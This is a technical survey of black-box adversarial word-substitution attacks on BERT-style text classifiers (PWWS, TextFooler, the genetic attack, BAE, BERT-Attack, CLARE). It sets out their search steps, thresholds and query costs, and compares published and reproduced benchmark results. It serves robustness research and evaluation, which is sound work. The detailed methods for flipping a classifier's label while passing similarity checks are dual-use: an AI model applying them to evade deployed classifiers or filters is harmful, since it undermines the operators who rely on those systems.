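PWWS could have started with a different word, because its ranking also depends on how much a word's best substitute lowers the score, while TextFooler's depends only on the word's importance. Suppose the saliencies equal the importances above, and the best substitutes in the original text lower the score by 0.15 for "wonderful" and 0.20 for "charming". The softmax weight of "wonderful" is e^{0.30 − 0.18} ≈ 1.13 times that of "charming". Since 1.13 × 0.15 ≈ 0.17 is less than 0.20, PWWS would replace "charming" first.

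PWWS needs more queries on easy texts than TextFooler because it tests every candidate for every word before changing any, while TextFooler tests candidates only for the words it reaches. Against BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for film reviews averaging 20 words, and 1,134 for reviews averaging 215 words.

### The genetic attack

In a greedy search, a poor early choice stays in the text. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) avoid this in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* by using a genetic algorithm, a kind of search that imitates natural selection. It works on 60 altered versions of a text at once and recombines the better ones.

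Its basic step, which Alzantot and colleagues call Perturb, changes one word.

1. It picks a word at random, and words with more close neighbours have a higher chance. It leaves out common articles and prepositions.
2. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings and discards any that are more than 0.5 away.
3. A language model ranks the remaining words by how well they fit the context, and the best four stay.
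4. It queries the classifier and inserts the candidate that most raises the score of the label the attacker wants. For a positive review, that label is "negative".

The attack applies Perturb 60 times to the original text to create the first generation. If the classifier assigns the wanted label to the version with the highest score for that label, the attack stops. Otherwise, this version passes unchanged into the next generation, and the attack makes 59 new ones. For each, it draws two parents with probabilities proportional to their scores, takes each word from either parent with equal probability, and applies Perturb to the result. The attack fails if it has not succeeded after 20 generations.

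Mixing two parents can combine useful edits. If one version of the invented review has "cute" for "charming" and another has "cunning" for "clever", a quarter of their children will inherit both changes before Perturb adds another. A child can also lose a weak edit by taking the original word from its other parent. To test whether mixing helps, Alzantot and colleagues applied Perturb greedily, without a population. The greedy version succeeded on 52% of film reviews, while the genetic version succeeded on 97% and changed fewer words.

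The first generation takes up to 60 × 4 = 240 queries and each later one up to 59 × 4 = 236, so a full run of 20 generations takes about 5,000, even if the program never scores the same text twice. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran this search and TextFooler's under the same constraints and found that the genetic search used over 40 times as many queries.

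Alzantot and colleagues limit changes to 20% of the words in film reviews and 25% in textual entailment, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. They do not test the similarity of whole sentences. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) reports that the language model removes 65% of candidates on average. But the model only ranks candidates, so up to four of the eight neighbours remain even when all eight fit the context badly.

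At its best, the attack changes the classifier's answer while preserving the meaning of the text. One review complains of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying" and changed two neutral words elsewhere. The new version is still clearly negative, but the classifier went from 78.0% confidence in "negative" to 59.8% in "positive".

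### What each attack accepts as a synonym

The table gives the constraints as the original papers describe them.

| | PWWS | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per word | All WordNet synonyms, plus one entity for a named entity | Up to 50 neighbours | Up to 8 neighbours, cut to 4 by a language model |
| Closeness of old and new word | No threshold | Cosine above 0.7 | Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 |
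| Part of speech | No separate test | Must match | No separate test |
| Sentence similarity | No test | Above ε, value not given | No test |
| Share of words changed | No limit | No limit | At most 20% or 25% |

Sources differ on TextFooler's word-similarity threshold, δ. In the 2020 conference version of their paper, Jin and colleagues set N to 50 and δ to 0.7, which they say balances variety against closeness of meaning. Morris and colleagues, in their reevaluation, give the threshold as 0.5. (They call it a minimum cosine distance, but they mean similarity.) According to a comment in TextAttack's code for the recipe, the paper gives 0.7, but the released code and some test results show 0.5.

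The two statements aren't independent evidence, because some of the same researchers wrote both. But the comment is specific, and if it is right, Jin and colleagues obtained their published results with a looser attack than the one they describe. Lowering the cosine threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 widens the largest allowed angle between two word vectors from about 46° to 60°. This can only add candidates, and the added ones are the least similar to the original word.

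The genetic attack's threshold raises a similar problem. For vectors of length 1,

|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v),

so a maximum distance of 0.5 corresponds to a minimum cosine of 0.875. Morris and colleagues give 0.75 in the reevaluation, which is the result if 0.5 is the maximum *squared* distance. The recipe printed in the TextAttack paper by Morris and colleagues does set 0.5 as a limit on squared distance, while Alzantot and colleagues describe their measure as Euclidean. On either reading, the genetic attack demands closer synonyms than TextFooler does, so a higher success rate for TextFooler wouldn't show that it searches better.

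The sentence-similarity test also differs between paper and code. Jin and colleagues describe cosine similarity, but according to the comments in TextAttack's recipe, the released code uses the angle between the two sentence vectors and omits a division by π. The omission made the test stricter. With a threshold of 0.5, dividing by π would have allowed angles of up to 90°, while the code allows only 0.5 radians, or about 29°, which is a cosine of at least 0.88.

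Even so, a text can end up far from its original. Jin and colleagues describe comparing each new version with the source text, but their algorithm compares it with the text just before the latest edit, as does TextAttack's recipe. Two successive edits of about 29° each could both pass the test and, in the worst case, leave the final text 57° from the original, with a cosine of 0.54. The recipe also compares only a window of 15 words and skips the test for shorter texts, so the invented 11-word review would get no sentence-similarity check. It also accepts swaps between nouns and verbs, which the paper's part-of-speech rule forbids.

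## Masking words and filling the gaps with a language model

PWWS, TextFooler and the genetic attack all start from a list of words similar to the original, and that list doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) illustrates the problem with the sentence "The restaurant service was poor". A synonym list for "poor" may include "broke", while a language model that uses the other words as context is more likely to suggest "terrible".

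Three attacks from 2020, BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE, take their new words from a masked language model. BERT-Attack only replaces words, while BAE can also insert them. CLARE has the widest range of edits because it can replace words, insert them and merge two into one.

### CLARE's three actions

Li and colleagues define three actions that CLARE can take at any position in a text. Each one adds a mask, written here as a blank, and the language model proposes words to fill it.

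- Replace masks one word and fills the blank, as when "amazing" takes the place of "fantastic" in the earlier film example.
- Insert adds a mask after a word and keeps all the existing words. "I recommend" becomes "I ___ recommend" and then, for example, "I highly recommend".
- Merge puts a single mask over two neighbouring words, so the text becomes one word shorter. The new word can be one of the two it covers. If "York" fills the blank that covered "New York", the attack has in effect deleted "New".

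Li and colleagues restrict Merge to noun phrases because they found this made the results more grammatical. Without the restriction, one mask could cover "was quiet" in "the table was quiet" and leave the clause without a verb.

The language model is a small version of RoBERTa with a vocabulary of 50,265 entries, most of which would make no sense in a given blank. Let x be the original text, x̃ the text with a blank in it, and x̃_z the text after the word z has filled the blank. CLARE considers only the words in the candidate set

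Z = { z ∈ V : p(z | x̃) > k and sim(x, x̃_z) > ℓ }.

Here V is the vocabulary, p(z | x̃) is the probability that the language model gives to z in that blank, and sim is the sentence similarity. Li and colleagues set k to 0.005 and ℓ to 0.7. The first condition is meant to keep the text fluent and the second to preserve its meaning. Because the probabilities at a blank add up to 1, fewer than 200 words can meet the first condition. On average, 42 words meet both.

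When Li and colleagues removed the first condition, CLARE succeeded more often but its texts became much less fluent.

From the candidate set, CLARE picks the word that hurts the classifier's prediction most:

z* = argmin P(y | x̃_z), over all z in Z,

where P(y | x) is again the target classifier's score for the right label y. If the set is empty, CLARE drops the action.

### From single actions to an attack

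To decide which actions to use, CLARE gives each action a the score

s(a) = −P(y | a(x)),

where a(x) is the original text after that action alone. The minus sign puts the most damaging action at the top of the ranking. The attack then runs as follows.

1. At each position, CLARE finds the best infill for Replace, Insert and Merge, and keeps whichever of the three actions scores highest.
2. It takes the highest-scoring action from the resulting list, removes it from the list and applies it to the current text.
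3. If the classifier's label has changed, CLARE returns the text. Otherwise it goes back to step 2. It gives up after T actions.

Keeping only one action per position prevents pointless chains, such as merging "New York" into "Seattle" and then replacing "Seattle" with "Boston".

CLARE carries out all of step 1 on the original text. Like PWWS, it doesn't recalculate the effect of a substitution after making others, so an infill that suited the original context may no longer fit once a neighbouring word has changed. CLARE also tests the similarity of each edit to the original separately, and never tests the text with all the edits combined.

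Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack*, identify a further weakness of CLARE. It ranks edits only by how low they push the right label's score, which can mislead it when the classifier has three or more labels. Suppose one edit leaves scores of 0.44 for the right label and 0.29 and 0.27 for the others, while a second edit leaves 0.47, 0.46 and 0.07. CLARE ranks the first edit higher, although the second leaves the right label only 0.01 ahead of another label. Liu and colleagues' attack, PDBS, uses CLARE's three actions but ranks edits by the gap between the right label's score and the highest score among the other labels. It also carries several partly edited texts forward at each step, so one poor early choice matters less.

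### One review through all three actions

The review and all the numbers in this example are invented. A sentiment classifier gives "The food was good and the corner table was quiet" a score of 0.94 for "positive". The table lists some of the language model's infills for three blanks.

| Action | Infill | Infill probability | Sentence similarity | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "good" | great | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
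| Replace "good" | fine | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Replace "good" | bad | 0.02 | 0.66 (too low) | no query |
| Replace "good" | edible | 0.002 (too low) | no test | no query |
| Insert after "good" | too | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Insert after "good" | enough | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Merge "corner table" | restaurant | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Merge "corner table" | place | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Merge "corner table" | table | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

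At "good", the best replacement is "fine" and the best insertion is "enough". Merge isn't available because "good and" is not a noun phrase. CLARE keeps the insertion because its score of 0.62 is lower than the replacement's 0.71. At "corner", suppose that merging "corner table" into "place" lowers the score more than any replacement or insertion, and that the best actions elsewhere in the review all leave the score above 0.80.

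CLARE first inserts "enough", which lowers the score to 0.62, but the label stays "positive". It then applies the merger and gets "The food was good enough and the place was quiet". The score falls to 0.44, the label changes to "negative", and the attack stops. Li and colleagues count the insertion as one change and the merger as two, because neither "corner" nor "table" remains. That gives a modification rate of 30%.

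The result is fluent, and a reader might still call it mildly positive. But "good enough" is weaker praise than "good", and "quiet" may mean that the restaurant is empty.

### "Chipmaker" and "Qualcomm"

One of Li and colleagues' real examples is a news story, labelled science and technology, about talks between Sprint and Qualcomm. It mentions "a network the chipmaker is building to deliver live television" to mobile phones. CLARE merges "the chipmaker" into "Qualcomm" and replaces "live" with "cable". The classifier then labels the story business.

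In the merger, the language model uses context to fill the blank. The story has already named Qualcomm, so the name fits and refers to the same company. A list of synonyms for "chipmaker" would not include that name. TextFooler's version of the same passage reads "the chipmaker is consolidation to doing viva television".

However, CLARE's version also drops the fact that Qualcomm makes chips, one of the clearest signs that the story was about technology, and changes live television to cable television, a different service. A story about two companies in talks could reasonably count as business news even before the attack, so it is hard to tell whether the classifier has made a mistake.

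CLARE can also edit words that TextFooler cannot. For example, "cybersecurity" is missing from the vocabulary of TextFooler's word vectors, so TextFooler cannot replace it. In a story about the resignation of "the government's cybersecurity chief", CLARE's candidates to replace "cybersecurity" include "encryption" and "surveillance". Its candidates for merging "cybersecurity chief" include "consultant" and "secretary". All of these fit the sentence, but they change the person's job.

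### Fitting the context and keeping the meaning

In the simplest case, from Garg and Ramakrishnan, a masked language model may replace "good" with "bad" in "the food was good", because both words are likely in that position. A longer text can narrow the choice. For example, praise is more likely than criticism after "we will certainly be back because". In short reviews, the masked word is often the only such clue.

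CLARE's fluency condition therefore can't exclude "bad", and neither can a part-of-speech test, since both words are adjectives. Only the sentence-similarity condition is meant to exclude such words. If "bad" meets that condition, CLARE will probably choose it, because the search tends to pick words that lower the score for "positive".

The invented table was generous in letting the similarity test reject "bad" at 0.66. Consider a very simple sentence encoder that adds up the vectors of a text's words, and suppose that all the word vectors have the same length and stand at right angles to one another. Replacing one of n words then gives a cosine of

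(n − 1) / n.

In this simplified case, the similarity is 0.9 for a ten-word review and 0.75 for "the food was good", whatever the new word is. Both values are above CLARE's threshold. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which Li and colleagues use, is more sophisticated and can respond more strongly to some words than to others. But it still compares two nearly identical texts, while the label may depend on the one word that differs.

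Li and colleagues reduce this dilution in long texts by comparing only a window of 15 words around the edit. But their threshold of 0.7 is fairly lenient compared with TextFooler's released code, which requires a cosine of at least 0.88.

Garg and Ramakrishnan found a sign that similarity scores can be misleading. Texts from the version of BAE that both replaces and inserts words had higher average similarity scores than texts from the version that only replaces them, yet human readers identified the original sentiment less reliably in the higher-scoring texts.

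Some of Li and colleagues' published examples also change the meaning, even when the attack only adds a word:

- An encyclopedia entry describes Yellow Rat Bastard, a clothing store in New York, and has the label "company". CLARE inserts "Mall" after the name, and the classifier changes its answer to "building". A mall is a building, so the new answer is at least defensible.
- In a textual entailment example, a woman snaps her fingers and says a word, "but nothing happened". The classifier has to decide how this relates to the claim that she became frustrated when the spell didn't work. The right label is "neutral". CLARE changes the passage to "nothing unexpected happened", and the classifier answers "contradiction". On one reading, the altered passage implies that the spell did work, and in that case the classifier is right.
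- A restaurant review praises a soup that "doesn't just taste like hot water" and adds that orders come out fast. CLARE inserts "bland" before "like" and "awfully" before "fast", and the label changes from "positive" to "negative". The review is still clearly favourable, so this looks like a valid adversarial example.

All three texts are fairly fluent, which makes the doubtful cases harder to spot than TextFooler's garbled ones. In Li and colleagues' human comparison, judges more often chose CLARE's text than TextFooler's as closer to the original. However, the closer text can still differ enough from the original to need a new label.

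### BERT-Attack leaves the word visible

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020; not the CLARE team) addresses the problem by leaving the word to be replaced in the language model's input. In the paper's example, "I like the cat", masking "cat" leaves words that fit "dog" equally well. When "cat" stays in the input, BERT's proposals are more likely to have a related meaning.

The attack has two stages.

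1. It replaces each word in turn with a mask, sends the result to the target classifier and records how far the right label's score falls. It then ranks the words by this fall and keeps only a set percentage of them.
2. It gives the unmasked text to BERT and takes the K most probable words at every position. Starting with the most important word, it tries these candidates on the target classifier. If one flips the label, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the most damaging candidate and goes on to the next word.

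Leaving the words visible also saves time, because BERT can propose candidates for every position in a single pass. With masks, it would need a separate pass for each word. But the candidates for later words don't reflect substitutions the attack has already made.

BERT splits rare words into pieces, which complicates the second stage. For a word of t pieces, BERT-Attack forms all Kᵗ combinations of the K candidates proposed for each piece and ranks them by perplexity. With K = 10 and three pieces, there are 1,000 combinations.

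Even when the original word is left unmasked, the candidates can include its antonym. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so in sentiment tasks they use a dictionary to remove antonyms from the candidates. This should remove "bad" as a replacement for "good", but it can't remove a word such as "edible", which changes the sentiment without being a listed antonym.

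### BAE masks words and inserts new ones

BAE ranks words by the effect of deleting each one, as TextFooler does. Starting with the most important word, it then masks the word or inserts a new mask directly to its left or right. BERT proposes 50 words for the mask. BAE discards those that bring the sentence's similarity to the original below 0.8. When replacing a word, it also discards candidates with a different part of speech.

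BAE has four modes. BAE-R only replaces words, and BAE-I only inserts them. BAE-R/I does one or the other at each word, and BAE-R+I replaces the word and then inserts another beside it. In one example, BAE-R changes "Our server was great and we had perfect service" to "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service". The classifier's label changes to "negative", although the new sentence is still favourable.

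Unlike CLARE and BERT-Attack, BAE gives the language model the text with all earlier edits in place. When several candidates flip the label, BAE, like TextFooler, chooses the one with the highest sentence similarity, whereas CLARE chooses the one that leaves the lowest score for the original label. Suppose "fine" and "bad" both pass the similarity test, and "fine" leaves a score of 0.45 for "positive" while "bad" leaves 0.04. CLARE would choose "bad", and BAE would probably choose "fine".

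| | CLARE | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | Replace, insert, merge | Replace | Replace, insert or both |
| Positions ranked by | Damage done by the best infill | Fall in score when a mask hides the word | Fall in score without the word |
| Word to be replaced | Masked | Visible to the language model | Masked |
| Choice among infills that flip the label | Lowest score for the right label | The first one tried | Highest sentence similarity |
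| Main protection of meaning | Similarity above 0.7 | Visible word; antonym filter for sentiment | Similarity above 0.8; same part of speech for replacements |

Other accounts are less clear about these differences. Li and colleagues describe BERT-Attack as similar to CLARE with only the Replace action, which suggests that it masks the word it replaces, but Li, Ma and colleagues state explicitly that it doesn't. The confusion may come from the first stage of BERT-Attack, which masks each word, but only to hide it from the target classifier. Liu and colleagues write that BAE inserts words when it looks for vulnerable positions, but Garg and Ramakrishnan find the positions by deleting words and insert words afterwards.

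Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), in *Saliency Attention and Semantic Similarity-Driven Adversarial Perturbation*, wrongly describe CLARE as choosing words by their gradients, which would make it a white-box attack. CLARE, as Li and colleagues designed it, uses only the classifier's outputs. Waghela and colleagues report that their own attack outperforms CLARE, but if they ran CLARE as they describe it, they compared their attack with a different method.

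The methods also overlap in software. The version of BAE in OpenAttack, another library of text attacks, is adapted from the BERT-Attack code because the two methods are so similar. TextAttack has a single component, *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM*, based on BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE, with a setting that selects the method.

### CLARE as an attack and as augmentation in TextAttack

On their code page, Li and colleagues describe TextAttack's version of CLARE as a third-party implementation. It differs from their algorithm in several ways. Its minimum infill probability is the published 0.005 for Merge but 0.0005 for Replace, and Insert has no minimum. The recipe takes at most 50 candidates for each blank.

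TextAttack also searches differently. Li and colleagues rank all the actions once, but TextAttack's greedy search lists the possible edits again after every edit, based on the current text. The similarity test compares each new version with the original, so it covers all the changes so far and not just the latest one. However, the recipe skips this test for texts of fewer than 15 words, so it would not reject "bad" in the ten-word restaurant review.

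The augmentation recipe in TextAttack's *Augmenter Recipes* uses the same three transformations and the same constraints, all with the same settings. It picks at random among the permitted edits instead of searching for a harmful one.

The random choice doesn't depend on the language model's infill probabilities, so a very unlikely insertion has the same chance as a highly probable one if both are among the 50 candidates. Because Insert has no minimum probability, it will often contribute more candidates than the other two actions, so the copies probably contain more insertions than replacements or mergers. A low minimum also matters more in augmentation than in an attack that stops at the first success, because every copy goes into the training data.

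The augmentation recipe could also sample "bad" for the restaurant review and keep the label "positive". It would do this only occasionally, because "bad" is one of many possible edits, whereas the attack would search for it.

### Why CLARE needs many queries

CLARE has to query the target classifier for every word in every candidate set before it makes its first edit. Li and colleagues' news stories average 46 words. With 42 candidates per action and all three actions available everywhere, that would take

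46 × 3 × 42 = 5,796 queries.

Merge is available only at noun phrases, so the true number is lower. Replace and Insert alone account for 46 × 2 × 42 = 3,864. Applying the chosen actions adds at most T more.

BERT-Attack and BAE avoid most of this work by first ranking the positions, which takes about one query per word, and then testing candidates only at the positions they reach. Li, Ma and colleagues report an average of 213 queries for BERT-Attack on news stories of similar length and 357 for TextFooler. The ranking can miss effective substitutions because it measures the effect of removing a word rather than the effect of replacing it with an available substitute. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why even a replacement-only version of CLARE did better than BERT-Attack in their tests.

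TextAttack's version can need even more queries, because it tests a new set of candidates after each edit. *CERT-ED* (2024) tests CLARE against two defended classifiers and reports averages of 4,253 and 8,891 queries per news story, even with a limit of 10,000.

Developers who run the classifier on their own computers can manage this many queries. Li and colleagues' version took about seven seconds per text on a single graphics card. So many queries are harder to manage for an outside attacker who has to pay for each one or whose account gets blocked after too many. CLARE would typically use up the 100 queries that Liang and colleagues allow in their comparison of label-only attacks before it had finished testing candidates for the second word.

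## Benchmark experiments scored by automatic measures

In Li and colleagues' own tests, CLARE made many queries, but it flipped more labels than its rivals and its texts scored better for fluency, grammar and similarity to the originals. The researchers fine-tuned BERT for each task and attacked 1,000 random test texts of at most 100 words. Before the attack, BERT correctly labelled 95.9% of the Yelp reviews and 95.0% of AG News, a collection of news stories on four topics.

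Li and colleagues compared CLARE with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and a version of TextFooler that uses a small GPT-2 to keep only the 20% of candidates that best fit the context. They left out BAE because its results resemble BERT-Attack's. Every attack used the same similarity test to filter its candidates.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammar errors | Similarity |
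|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | None | – | – | 51.5 | – | – |
| | TextFooler | 77.0% | 16.6% | 163.3 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| | TextFooler + GPT-2 | 34.0% | 17.4% | 90.0 | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| | BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 10.7% | 90.8 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| | CLARE | 79.7% | 10.3% | 83.5 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| AG News | None | – | – | 62.8 | – | – |
| | TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| | TextFooler + GPT-2 | 23.1% | 21.9% | 144.6 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
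| | BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| | CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

On AG News, CLARE's lead in success rate is far too large to be chance. CLARE changed about three words in a story of average length, while TextFooler changed about eleven. On Yelp, TextFooler's success rate was only 2.7 points lower than CLARE's, which could be sampling error with 1,000 texts. The difference in fluency on Yelp was clearer, as TextFooler's texts had almost twice the perplexity of CLARE's.

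The GPT-2 filter removed more than half of TextFooler's successes on both datasets, which shows how much the attack depended on words that didn't fit. Perplexity also fell by almost half or more, but Li and colleagues measured it with a small GPT-2 too, so some of that improvement comes from filtering and scoring with similar models. LanguageTool, which doesn't have this problem, found nearly as many added errors on Yelp with the filter as without it.

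Two other datasets, MNLI and QNLI, consist of sentence pairs. MNLI tests textual entailment, and in QNLI the classifier decides whether a passage answers a question. TextFooler's success rate was 59.8% on MNLI and 57.8% on QNLI. BERT-Attack reached 82.7% on MNLI, and CLARE beat BERT-Attack by more than five points on all four datasets. CLARE's success rate varied more across four further datasets. It was 97.8% on film-review sentences averaging ten words, but 65.8% on encyclopedia entries with 14 possible labels.

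### Removing CLARE's constraints

Li and colleagues then removed parts of CLARE and repeated the AG News test.

| Version | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammar errors | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Replace only | 66.7% | 7.7% | 85.6 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Insert only | 68.1% | 7.2% | 93.1 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Merge only | 47.2% | 6.2% | 95.3 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
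| No minimum similarity | 82.4% | 6.9% | 86.8 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| No minimum infill probability | 95.7% | 6.8% | 162.8 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Without the minimum infill probability, CLARE flips nearly every label, but perplexity almost doubles and similarity drops sharply. Testing the whole vocabulary at every blank was too slow, so Li and colleagues applied the similarity test to 200 random words instead. A full search would probably have flipped even more labels.

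The extra successes alone can't account for the lower similarity. Suppose the looser attack flipped the original 79.1% of texts with the same average similarity of 0.76, and the other 16.6% were new. To bring the overall average down to 0.61, the new texts would need an average similarity of

(95.7 × 0.61 − 79.1 × 0.76) / 16.6 ≈ −0.10.

A negative cosine is implausible for texts that share over 90% of their words. The looser attack must therefore also have produced worse versions of texts whose labels CLARE could already flip. This fits CLARE's search, which picks the most damaging candidate even when a milder one would be enough.

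Removing the similarity test had a much smaller effect. Success rose by 3.3 points, similarity fell to 0.70, and perplexity hardly changed. The language model therefore does more than the similarity test to keep the similarity score high. It may not preserve the text's meaning, though, because its infills can include antonyms.

Merge alone gives the highest similarity and the fewest added errors in the table, but those averages cover only the 47.2% of texts it flipped, which were probably the easier ones. Insertion and replacement alone succeed about equally often, and combining all three actions raises the success rate 11 points above the better of the two.

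CLARE's lead over BERT-Attack also depends partly on its language model. When Li and colleagues replaced CLARE's small RoBERTa with the standard BERT, its success rate was still 78.4%, but it changed 8.3% of the words, with a perplexity of 95.2 and a similarity of 0.71. BERT-Attack, which also uses BERT, changed 7.9% of the words, with a perplexity of 90.6 and the same similarity. CLARE's success rate was still 15 points higher than BERT-Attack's, but its text quality was no longer better.

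Li and colleagues also varied the thresholds and plotted success against similarity and against perplexity. CLARE had the best curve in both plots. Such curves are better evidence than a single table row because they compare attacks at the same measured quality.

### TextFooler's published results and their reproduction

Jin and colleagues had reported much higher success rates for TextFooler. The table gives their results against BERT, also on 1,000 texts per dataset.

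| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 0.65 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.86 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 0.74 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 |
| Fake-news detection | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 |

Older networks did worse. A convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.2% to 0.0% after TextFooler changed 3.5% of the words. All three classifiers kept the most accuracy on fake-news detection, because TextFooler could easily make a real article look fake but rarely the reverse.

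Jin and colleagues also tested the altered texts on classifiers that the attack had not targeted, which gives an indirect check on whether the edits preserved meaning. BERT still labelled 87.9% of the IMDB reviews correctly when TextFooler had altered them to fool a recurrent network. If the edits had often reversed the sentiment, BERT's accuracy should have been lower. On SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs, BERT's accuracy on texts altered to fool two other classifiers was only 67.7% and 59.3%. Either the classifiers share weaknesses on that task or the edits changed the correct label more often, and this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

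In the appendix to *TextAttack*, Morris and colleagues compare published results with results from their own versions of the attacks. They used 1,000 texts per dataset, except for IMDB, where they used 100 because some attacks would have taken more than four days. Each cell gives the success rate and, where available, the share of words changed.

| Attack | Target and dataset | Published | TextAttack |
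|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | BERT, MR | 86.7%; 16.7% | 88.7%; 18.7% |
| TextFooler | BERT, IMDB | 85.0%; 6.1% | 100.0%; 7.2% |
| TextFooler | BERT, AG News | 86.7%; 22.0% | 79.5%; 23.5% |
| Genetic attack | Recurrent network, IMDB | 97.0%; 14.7% | 73.0%; 4.0% |
| BAE | Recurrent network, IMDB | 73.2% | 88.8%; 2.6% |
| BAE | BERT, MR | 48.3% | 61.5%; 15.2% |

Morris and colleagues expected a lower success rate for the genetic attack because they ran a later, faster version with a stricter language-model test. They attribute BAE's higher rate to the target network, which BAE's designers had trained with counter-fitted embeddings. TextAttack's network used ordinary embeddings, which makes it easier to fool with counter-fitted synonyms. That explanation is weak because BAE takes its words from BERT, not from counter-fitted synonyms. It also doesn't explain why BAE did 13 points better against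 BERT itself.

Jin and colleagues report a success rate of 86.7% for TextFooler against BERT on AG News, Morris and colleagues report 79.5%, and Li and colleagues report 56.1%. This 31-point range is wider than CLARE's 23-point lead over TextFooler. The difference is probably due partly to punctuation, which Li and colleagues kept because they found that removing it, as Jin and colleagues had done, made the classifier easier to fool. Comparing CLARE's 79.1% with the 86.7% in the TextFooler paper therefore doesn't show that TextFooler is stronger, and most comparisons across papers need the same caution.

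### Random edits without a search

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, measured how robust classifiers are to edits that were not chosen to fool them. They tested four language models, including large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, on five tasks. Their seven word-level edits included deletion, repetition, reordering and replacement with WordNet synonyms.

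Deletion, synonym replacement and negation can change the correct answer, so three people checked the samples edited in these ways, spending about a minute on each. They corrected wrong labels and discarded texts that no longer made sense, until they had 200 usable samples for each dataset. The table gives BERT's scores with at most one edit per text.

| Edit | Question types (TREC) | Sentiment of film reviews (SST) |
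|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Word repeated | 89.3% | 87.6% |
| Word deleted | 75.1% | 73.7% |
| Synonym replacement | 65.7% | 67.5% |
| Words reordered | 74.5% | 76.4% |

The scores for deletion and synonym replacement are unusually informative because the checkers had already dealt with changed labels, so these can't explain the errors. For example, RoBERTa misclassified "What is the diam of a golf game ball?" as a request for a definition, although it is still recognisable as a question about a diameter.

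The results for reordering are less secure because Moradi and Samwald didn't check those samples, although they later grouped reordering with the edits that may damage meaning. They showed 20 participants texts edited in these ways (deletion, synonym replacement, negation and reordering) without discarding the failures. The participants judged that 39% of the texts still made sense and kept their label, 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense. These figures include negation, which is supposed to change the meaning, so they don't give a failure rate for synonym replacement or deletion alone.

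These experiments can't be used to rank random edits directly against TextFooler or CLARE. Moradi and Samwald report accuracy over all samples, not a success rate, and they made a few random edits without searching for ones that fool the classifier. Most importantly, they discarded meaningless texts by hand before scoring the classifier, while the published success rates for TextFooler and CLARE were calculated without this filtering.

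### Newer runs of the same attacks

The figures above date from 2019 to 2021. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) reports new runs of PWWS and CLARE against DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and DeBERTa (a later related model). On AG News, CLARE flipped 97% of DistilBERT's labels and 92% of DeBERTa's, changing 8% of the words for both models. PWWS flipped 62% of DistilBERT's labels and 63% of DeBERTa's, changing 20% and 22% of the words respectively.

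To achieve this, CLARE needed an average of more than 8,000 queries per successful attack, compared with about 340 for PWWS. On the long IMDB reviews, it needed over 29,000 to fool DistilBERT. With a limit of 25,000 queries, its success rate against DeBERTa on those reviews was only 51%.

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) reran TextAttack's version of BAE in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. Their accuracy figures for BERT imply success rates of about 57% on MR and 14% on AG News, close to the 61.5% and 16.9% that Morris and colleagues obtained in 2020. Results seem fairly stable when the software and the type of classifier stay the same.

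Singh and colleagues compared BAE with GAversary, their own genetic attack, which has no part-of-speech or similarity constraint. GAversary lowered BERT's accuracy on MR to 19.5%, compared with 36.5% for BAE, but it changed more of the words (20.7% versus 13.7%). The average similarity scores were almost the same, at 0.84 and 0.85.

*WADBERT* (2026) describes a classifier that detects malicious web requests and reports accuracies between 63% and 84% under five attacks, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE. TextFooler had the lowest success rate, and the stronger attacks tended to make larger changes with lower similarity. It isn't clear what sentence similarity means for a web request, however, because an edited request can get a high similarity score from a sentence encoder and no longer work as an attack.

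### What the automatic scores can miss

The similarity score mostly reflects how many words have changed. The share of changed words accounted for 94% of the variation in average similarity across Jin and colleagues' classification experiments, and 97% across their entailment experiments. A score this predictable from a word count adds little information about which words changed, and whether the label is still right depends on that. Jin and colleagues, however, took the relationship as a sign that both measures are useful. Their regression used averages, so individual texts may vary more.

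The score is also unlikely to reveal a bad substitution that got past the filter, because both use the same encoder. Li and colleagues say they rely mostly on human judgements for their claim that CLARE preserves meaning better than TextFooler.

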